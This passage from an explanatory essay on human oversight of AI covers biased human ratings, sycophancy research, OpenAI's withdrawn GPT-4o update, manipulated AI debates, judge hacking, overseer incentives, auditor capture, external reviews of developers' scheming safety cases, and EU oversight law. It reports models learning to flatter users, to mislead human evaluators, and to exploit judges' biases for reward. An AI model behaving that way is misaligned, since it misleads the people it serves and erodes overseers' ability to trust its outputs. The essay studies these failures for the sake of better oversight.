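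The standard deviation of the scores is √(1² + 0.5² × 3²), or about 1.8. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 4.5 points here. Quality accounts for 1 of the 3.25 units of variance in the scores, so it contributes about 1.4 of those points. Flattery contributes the other 3.1. Because raters give only half credit for flattery, the chosen answer is about 6.3 points more flattering than average, or 2.1 standard deviations of flattery.

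With unbiased raters, the same selection would have raised quality by 2.5. The raters give a point of quality twice as much weight as a point of flattery, but flattery still decides most comparisons because the answers vary much more in flattery than in quality.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in quality, unbiased raters | Gain in quality, biased raters | Gain in flattery, in its own standard deviations |
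|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Quality keeps rising in this example because flattering answers are no worse than others. If more flattering answers tend to be worse, quality rises less. If the correlation between flattery and quality were below −2/3, the highest-scored answer would on average be worse than one picked at random.

Random error of the same size is much easier to reduce. Suppose raters ignore flattery, but each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5, as large as the effect of flattery on the scores above. With one rating per answer, the gain in quality is again only 1.4. But if 25 people rate each answer and the developer averages their scores, most of the error cancels out and the gain rises to 2.4. If all 25 raters overvalue flattery, averaging their scores leaves the gain at 1.4.

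Learning from many choices is similar to averaging them for a reward model. Random errors have no consistent connection to what the answers contain, so they largely cancel out with enough data. But a bias that judges share is consistently tied to the content of the answers, so more data helps the reward model learn it more precisely.

### Sycophancy and persuasion

The best-known example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct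 one. Optimising answers for a reward model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

That gave human ratings a plausible role in sycophancy, but other researchers had found the behaviour in models not yet trained on such ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, therefore measured it in 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so ratings may not be the only cause.

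Measurements of sycophancy are open to dispute. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways researchers have measured it, and object that the research doesn't examine how people perceive the answers. Sycophancy is also hard to separate from related behaviour. A model that changes its answer after an objection may be giving in, or may be giving reasonable weight to what the user knows.

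Sycophancy depends on agreeing with the user, but a model could also learn to make wrong answers look right to anyone. Wen and colleagues tested this on question answering and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF made the models more convincing to human evaluators but no more correct.

To check whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness then rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators said they were unsure because the explanations were unconvincing, and nothing in this training had rewarded good explanations. In the first group of models, approval had risen without a matching rise in correctness. The contrast supports the view that those models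 had learned to exploit weaknesses in human judgement. The researchers could use a perfect reward only because they already had the answers.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

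The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal had seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users may also give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

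The trial with users was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures it uses in such trials. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in a trial that measures it. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

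The case shows a company acting on biased feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback, because OpenAI combined several changes, including changes to memory and the freshness of the training data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

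### Manipulated debates

One proposed protection against persuasive but wrong answers is to have two AI systems debate in front of a judge. If one debater hides a weak argument behind impressive wording, the other has an incentive to expose it. Proponents hope this makes true answers easier to defend than false ones. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can still be manipulated in these debates.

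The study used 68 debates based on four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI argued that the culprit was guilty, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers had often blamed. The debaters first described the facts, then made their accusations, then answered each other. They could interpret the evidence differently but were not allowed to invent any.

Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, in which either the true or the false side used a style meant to exploit a bias in the judge. The styles were verbosity, fallacious reasoning, needless jargon, and anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first. Because the true side used each style in some debates and the false side used it in others, the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

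After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit. The manipulation shifted their verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used the manipulation and how often they chose it when its opponent did. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would choose the side that used the manipulation.

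The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, because only a fraction of the judges saw each style, and there was no evidence that the effects differed. The verbosity result is also hard to interpret as a bias, because the longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason that judges may have been right to give some weight.

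Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. They rewrote debates that failed this test. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of a typical attempt at manipulation. But training against a judge also selects for manipulations that work, and it does so over far more attempts, so it could find stronger ones than these.

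The design also weakened debate's main protection, the opponent's chance to rebut. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments but left the opponent's speeches, which answered the original version, unchanged. The opponent therefore could not point out the new fallacy or explain that the jargon added nothing. The experiment shows that a judge can be swayed while reading both sides, but it did not test how well an opponent who noticed the manipulation could counter it.

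After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias. Only 30% of those who had seen a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. This group had chosen that side less often than the rest (48% against 63%). Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, or they may have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it. Since the questions came after the verdicts, the answers can't show which happened first.

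Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the manipulation. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so one pair may simply have been harder. The figures imply that judges were right only about half the time overall. Style probably has more influence when people find the evidence this hard to assess.

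In these debates, the researchers told the AI which styles to use, so the results don't show whether an AI would discover such styles for itself.

### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. There is evidence that AI systems learn to do this to AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that when developers train a model on another model's verdicts, the judge "gets hacked" and wrongly gives high rewards. They found that adding a debate opponent reduced the problem.

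Models can also learn to exploit a judge's biases in debates. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that debate training rewards a model for persuading the judge, not directly for honesty. The training changes the debaters but not the judge, so they have many chances to find weaknesses that the judge never learns to correct. Their debaters became more accurate and also learned to hack the judge.

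Selecting the best-scored of several outputs can also favour those that exploit the judge's biases, even without further training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that selecting outputs by a judge's scores sometimes favoured those that suited that particular judge, and that more rounds of debate helped when this happened.

People might be easier or harder to exploit than these models. But training on human ratings has the same structure, and a judge who is right on average can still be vulnerable. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) analyses why, using forms of debate that break a large question into small ones and ask a person to answer only a few. Repeating a question can reveal the right answer if the person's errors are random. But if the person is consistently wrong about that question, asking again produces the same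 mistake, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

A judge with high accuracy on ordinary questions may still be unreliable in a debate, because trained debaters influence which questions arise. Suppose a judge would be wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask. If the judge had to answer ten of these questions, chosen at random, the chance of at least one error would be about 10%. But if a dishonest debater can steer the argument toward the questions the judge gets wrong, the judge could be wrong almost every time.

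Hilton and Irving propose a stricter rule for debates in which one AI defends a claim and another attacks it. The attacker may choose a small share of the possible questions, such as 1%, and replace the human's answers to them with any others. The defender wins only if its argument still holds. An argument that a bridge is safe would fail if it rested on a single answer that the attacker could replace, but it might hold if it had several independent lines of support and the attacker couldn't replace enough answers to defeat them all.

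It is hard to decide what the 1% is a share of. If it means 1% of the questions people normally ask, the attacker may be able to replace every answer relevant to a particular debate, because the questions relevant to one debate are a small part of the total. Even true claims would then be impossible to defend. A commenter on the post raised a version of this objection. If it means 1% of the questions that trained debaters ask, researchers can observe those questions, but they may be strange, and nobody knows whether people would answer 99% of them correctly.

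Another commenter asked how researchers could measure a judge's error rate on questions without known answers. One reply suggested comparing the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. This would help find errors that come from haste or ignorance, but would miss any bias the experts share with the judge.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata similarly showed in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, suggested that juries with varied members might reduce the risk, and stressed the worst case. A study like Carro and colleagues', which assigns claims to debaters and measures average accuracy, can find that debate helps people without showing how they would fare against a debater that looks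 for claims they get wrong.

### Correcting for biased ratings

If researchers could tell which ratings were biased, they could give them less weight. Horter and colleagues do this by changing β, the rationality parameter, for each choice instead of fixing it for all of them. A language model first estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is then:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

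The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 10% estimated chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, while one with a 90% chance gets 0.02 and has almost no influence on the reward.

Earlier methods adjusted β for factors such as a rater's expertise or a question's difficulty. But some people answer tricky questions correctly, and their choices are especially informative. In a well-known psychological test, people read about Linda, who was active in social causes as a student. Most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A method that gave little weight to every answer to this question would lose the information in the correct ones. Horter and colleagues instead assess the chosen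 answer, so a rater who answers correctly keeps nearly full influence.

The method was tested on questions designed to trigger biases, with simulated raters who favoured the biased answer at least half the time. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42% of the time.

| Share of ratings favouring the biased answer | Correct answers with fixed β | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
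| 50% | 48% | 83% |
| 75% | 2% | 68% |
| 83% | 2% | 54% |

In the middle row, training also amplified the bias. A quarter of the ratings favoured the correct answer, but after ordinary training the chatbot gave it only 2% of the time. The reward model had learned that the biased answer usually wins, so the chatbot learned to give that answer nearly always.

Adjusting β improved accuracy substantially, but the gain depended on how well the detector recognised the bias. In the larger of two datasets, the method raised accuracy by more than 80 points over ordinary training for the 21 types of bias that the detector identified at least 85% of the time. For the four types on which the detector performed close to chance, the gain was at most one point.

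The detector also depended on known answers. It was systematically backwards on some biases, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse those errors, and they also used known answers to choose k and θ. This is practical for familiar biases with textbook examples, but much less so for a slant nobody has identified. If the detector learned from human ratings, it may share the raters' slant and fail to flag it. Because the raters were simulated, the results don't show how well the method would work on the messier choices of real people.

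Britain's AI Security Institute lists other possible corrections in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, including giving more weight to confident ratings and letting raters question the model or take longer to decide. Weighting by confidence would help only if people felt less sure when they were wrong. In the coding experiment with silent defects, participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

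### Bias or preference?

Someone has to decide that a slant is a mistake before correcting it. In the flattery example, the raters' scores equalled quality plus half of flattery. The raters may have wanted only quality but found flattering answers more believable, or they may have enjoyed flattery and valued it half as much as quality. Either kind of rater would give the same scores, so no amount of rating data could tell them apart. The right response would differ, because removing the effect of flattery would help the first kind get what they wanted but override the wishes of the second.

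In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate obstacles to supervising AI, but the two can look the same in a set of ratings. If older raters prefer longer answers, for example, they may be mistaking length for quality, or they may have a use for the extra detail.

Other evidence can sometimes settle the matter. In the Linda problem, the laws of probability show which answer is wrong, and most people who want to judge probability correctly would presumably want to follow them. Horter and colleagues limit their corrections to biases that psychologists have studied for decades, but still acknowledge that a language model risks paternalism when it overrules people's stated preferences.

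Developers could also ask people to rate an answer again after they have seen its consequences. Someone who liked being encouraged to leave a job might rate that advice differently six months later. But later ratings can also be biased, for instance if the person blames the advice for bad luck, and they come long after the developer wanted to use them.

Users reacted favourably to OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but some expert testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI first followed the users, then decided that this had been wrong. In a notice about withdrawing the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This judgement about what users would want on reflection may well be correct, but OpenAI could not have reached it from the thumbs-up data.

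## What do overseers gain or lose by intervening?

Flattery and persuasive arguments can mislead an overseer into approving bad work. An overseer who isn't misled may still approve it, because checking takes effort and objecting can bring trouble. Whether overseers intervene depends partly on what they personally stand to lose with each choice.

### One overseer's choice

A Nevada referee has to sign or change a draft ruling written by AI. Checking the draft takes time, c. A is the average blame the referee would get for signing a wrong draft, and R is the average blame for overruling a right one, counting undiscovered mistakes as zero. We can express all three in minutes of work the referee would do to avoid them.

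| What the referee does | Cost if the draft is right | Cost if the draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signs without checking | 0 | A |
| Checks and signs | c | c + A |
| Checks and corrects or overrules | c + R | c |

As before, e is the AI's error rate, h the referee's catch rate and f their false override rate. Checking costs the referee less than signing everything unread only if:

e × h × A > c + (1 − e) × f × R

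A referee avoids blame by catching errors, but spends time checking and gets blamed for any correct drafts they overrule.

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the referee catches 40% of its errors, checking takes 20 minutes, and nobody objects to wrong overrides. Checking is then worthwhile for the referee only if A, the expected penalty for approving a wrong ruling, is equivalent to more than 500 minutes of extra work. If only one wrong ruling in 20 is traced to the referee, the penalty in that case must be equivalent to 10,000 minutes, or about four weeks of full-time work. If the AI's error rate also falls to 2%, the penalty must be equivalent to about five months. With any smaller penalty, a referee who considers only their own workload and penalties should approve everything.

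A referee who is better at finding errors has more reason to look for them. A catch rate of 80% halves the necessary penalty. Most referees presumably also care about the claimant, which adds to A even when nobody discovers the mistake.

Once the referee has checked the draft, the time spent checking no longer affects whether they should overrule it. Let A be their penalty for approving a wrong draft and R their penalty for overruling a correct one. If they think the draft is wrong with probability P, overruling it has the lower expected penalty only if P is greater than R / (A + R). If the agency punishes wrong overrides three times as heavily as wrong approvals, signing has the lower expected penalty unless the referee is more than 75% sure that the draft is wrong. This is one reason a referee may approve a draft they think is probably wrong.

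Heavier penalties for wrong approvals can cause the opposite problem, in which the referee rejects everything unread. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the referee loses less by rejecting everything than by approving everything once the penalty for a wrong approval (A) is more than nine times the penalty for a wrong rejection (R). If checking takes long enough, rejecting everything is also better for the referee than checking.

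### Quotas and pay

Some organisations leave almost no time for checking. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims because the treatment was not listed for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. But no doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures can have added little to the software's decision.

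A target can also penalise overrides directly. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide coverage. Under a target like this, an employee who gives a patient more time faces the same penalty whether the decision is right or wrong, and so has a reason to follow the algorithm even when certain that it is wrong.

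People who rate chatbots' answers face similar pressure. In 2025, a rater who worked on Google's AI through a contractor told The Guardian that the time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although the work included checking facts in long answers. Raters paid by the task have an even stronger reason to hurry, since working twice as fast doubles their hourly pay.

Paying overseers more does not necessarily improve their work. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that paying online workers more per task led them to do more tasks, but not to do them better. In a word-search task, people did better work when paid for each completed puzzle than when paid for each word found, and it cost the researchers less. Accurate ratings of AI answers are harder to reward this way, because the developer usually doesn't know the right rating. A developer could pay raters for agreeing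 with one another, but this would also reward any bias they share.

Raters can also save effort by handing the work to another AI. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked 44 online workers to summarise a text, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. If raters do the same, a developer that pays for human judgement may be training its model on another model's output.

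### Liability for following or rejecting advice

Overseers can face more legal risk for wrongly overruling an AI than for making the same mistake without one. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. It was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, but the difference between that and the 56% could be due to chance.

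All three radiologists made the same mistake, but the one who had rejected the AI's correct advice fared worst. Radiologists who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to report whatever the AI flags, because a missed bleed is more likely to get them sued than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

In an earlier experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI and then chosen a drug dose that harmed a patient. If the AI had recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favourably for following its advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with one another.

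Liability can also fall on the company that makes or uses the AI. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive in February 2025. The main remaining instrument is a revised directive on defective products, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It requires companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, lets courts presume that a product was defective.

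Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators struggle to tell whether overseers could step in. They can confirm that a company appointed and trained someone, but not that this person would notice a mistake. A company could make its claim that overseers can step in believable by promising to compensate clients if oversight fails. But if clients can prove only half of the failures, the company must promise at least twice the loss for each proven failure to compensate them fully on average. Courts in some countries, including the United States, will not enforce promises to pay much more than the actual loss. Bauer's model is theoretical, and its figures come from assumed cases.

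### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

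In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over when necessary, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had broken the rules, but Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when the car drove itself, and had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

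This kind of blame does little to improve oversight. In the formula, A is very large, but so is c, because few people can watch a car drive itself for hours without losing concentration. The threat of prosecution doesn't make concentrating much easier. It may also weaken the organisation's incentive to improve the job, since the overseer bears some of the consequences when something goes wrong.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of leniency

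A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. The economist Alex Albright studied this among judges in Kentucky, who decide whether defendants must pay bail to stay out of jail before trial. Judges who worry about their reputation have a reason to be strict, because the mistake is public if they release someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out if they jail someone who would have caused no trouble.

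In 2011, Kentucky began to recommend release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but not for those with high scores. Albright compared decisions on defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high scores to separate the effect of the recommendation from the information in the score. For these defendants, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40%.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the official system had recommended release. Data on decisions can't directly show what the judges were thinking, and some may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what lawmakers wanted. Either way, the judges responded to something other than the prediction of risk.

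Whether the extra leniency was good depends on whom the judges released. More generally, an AI's recommendation lowers the blame an overseer faces for following it and raises the blame for rejecting it. An organisation that wants independent judgement could therefore give its overseers the AI's evidence without a recommendation, though they would then have to do more of the work themselves.

### Does accountability make people check?

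If overseers approve errors because nobody holds them responsible, making them answer for their decisions should help. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this by having students monitor a simulated flight with an unreliable computer aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed less bad advice than those who did not. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

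The result was weaker among professionals. In a 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Pilots answer for their flying every day, so one more instruction may have added little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, in which case the feeling did not cause the checking.

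A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know and who cares about how they reached the decision. If they know what that person wants to hear, they tend to agree with it. Accountability may therefore lead a referee whose manager publicly praises the AI tool to sign more drafts.

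### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Second-degree overseers, such as auditors, face a version of the referee's problem. An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client, while one who overlooks it will probably keep the client and may never be found out. Auditor capture occurs when dependence on clients leads auditors to serve the companies they are supposed to check. This can happen without bribery, because an auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely come to believe the client's explanation of an awkward result.

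The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

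The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Many auditors worked under both systems, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

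The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and central payment alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, because an auditor who no longer depends on the plant has less reason to lie but still little reason to climb a chimney and take a careful reading unless someone might check it.

### Outside reviews of AI developers

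AI developers assess the safety of their own products, sometimes in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked at least one of two things it would need: a good understanding of its situation and the ability to act as covertly as the most skilled humans.

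Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's safety case. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a developer's case for its own product. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model, or which employees would use the model and for what. The safety case also did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

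The reviewers challenged the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. One of their two main examples is a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any need for stealth. The other, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both cases were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail badly, but they are weaker evidence about whether a scheming AI could get past controls designed to stop it.

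These reviewers had little contact with the developer, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Three of its main claims were that the models were unlikely to be very good at covert action, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment.

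Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about more capable models.

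The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR described the review as relatively lightweight. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. After receiving Anthropic's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes and clarified some points, but did not change their conclusions.

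Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced different terms for later reviews. It gave six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

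The first results, in November, showed both the value and the limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

In a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, especially if faster progress would increase the risk. But outsiders can't judge the evidence for themselves, and METR acknowledged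 that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR was at least free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to state its main conclusions about risk.

### How independent is an evaluator?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR falls short of real independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of such ties. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access.

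METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this argument. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes to the report. Still, we can't tell from critical findings how much more critical a less dependent evaluator would have been. The Gujarat researchers could answer that question because they measured the pollution again, but nobody has a comparable measurement of the risk from Anthropic's models.

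The Indian experiment is hard to apply to AI mainly because AI risk is harder to measure than smoke. A smoke reading is a number that another team can check against a fixed limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI risk is premature because developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because training taught it to pass them. Better incentives can make auditors more willing to report what they find, but auditors would still lack a reliable way to measure the risk.

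### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

New commitments and laws require more outside auditing but may not change who the auditors depend on. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). If each company selects and pays its own auditor, the companies will be repeating the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

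Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But requiring independence does not by itself determine who hires the auditor, and an auditor with no shares in a developer may still want the developer to hire it again next year. The law would do more to prevent capture if a public body assigned the auditors and paid them from a fund that all developers contributed to, or at least rotated them, as Laux suggests.

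Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Some of these organisations may also work for several developers, which makes it harder to protect trade secrets. A regulator could start with a small list of qualified auditors and have a second auditor repeat part of each audit.

Anthropic has also tried to separate financial interests from oversight in its own structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have no shares of their own that would gain value if the company released a profitable but risky model. However, Fortune reported in October 2026 (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*) that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything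 else, and that the trust's powers can be amended.

The ban on holding stock removes a financial reason for trustees to approve a decision, but it doesn't give them a reason to examine the decision closely. To question a safety decision, they still have to spend time on it, understand the technical evidence and get that evidence from the company. They could instead elect directors and leave the checking to others.

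## How has human oversight worked in practice?

Laws that require human oversight mostly regulate whether a person takes part in a decision, and much less how well that person does the job. Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

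Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization could try to avoid it by having an employee approve every decision. European regulators have said that token approval doesn't count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating someone's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Approval by a bank employee therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22.

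Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

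The EU AI Act doesn't define competence or set a qualification, a test or a minimum rate of catching errors. It does require two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications. A hospital could plausibly comply by sending its staff on a course, without measuring how many of the AI's errors they catch. Awareness of bias is also a weak requirement. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment knew that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but still followed it about as readily as the fair AI.

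Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The rules for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas Annex III covers. Other high-risk systems, such as AI built into medical devices, have until 2028.

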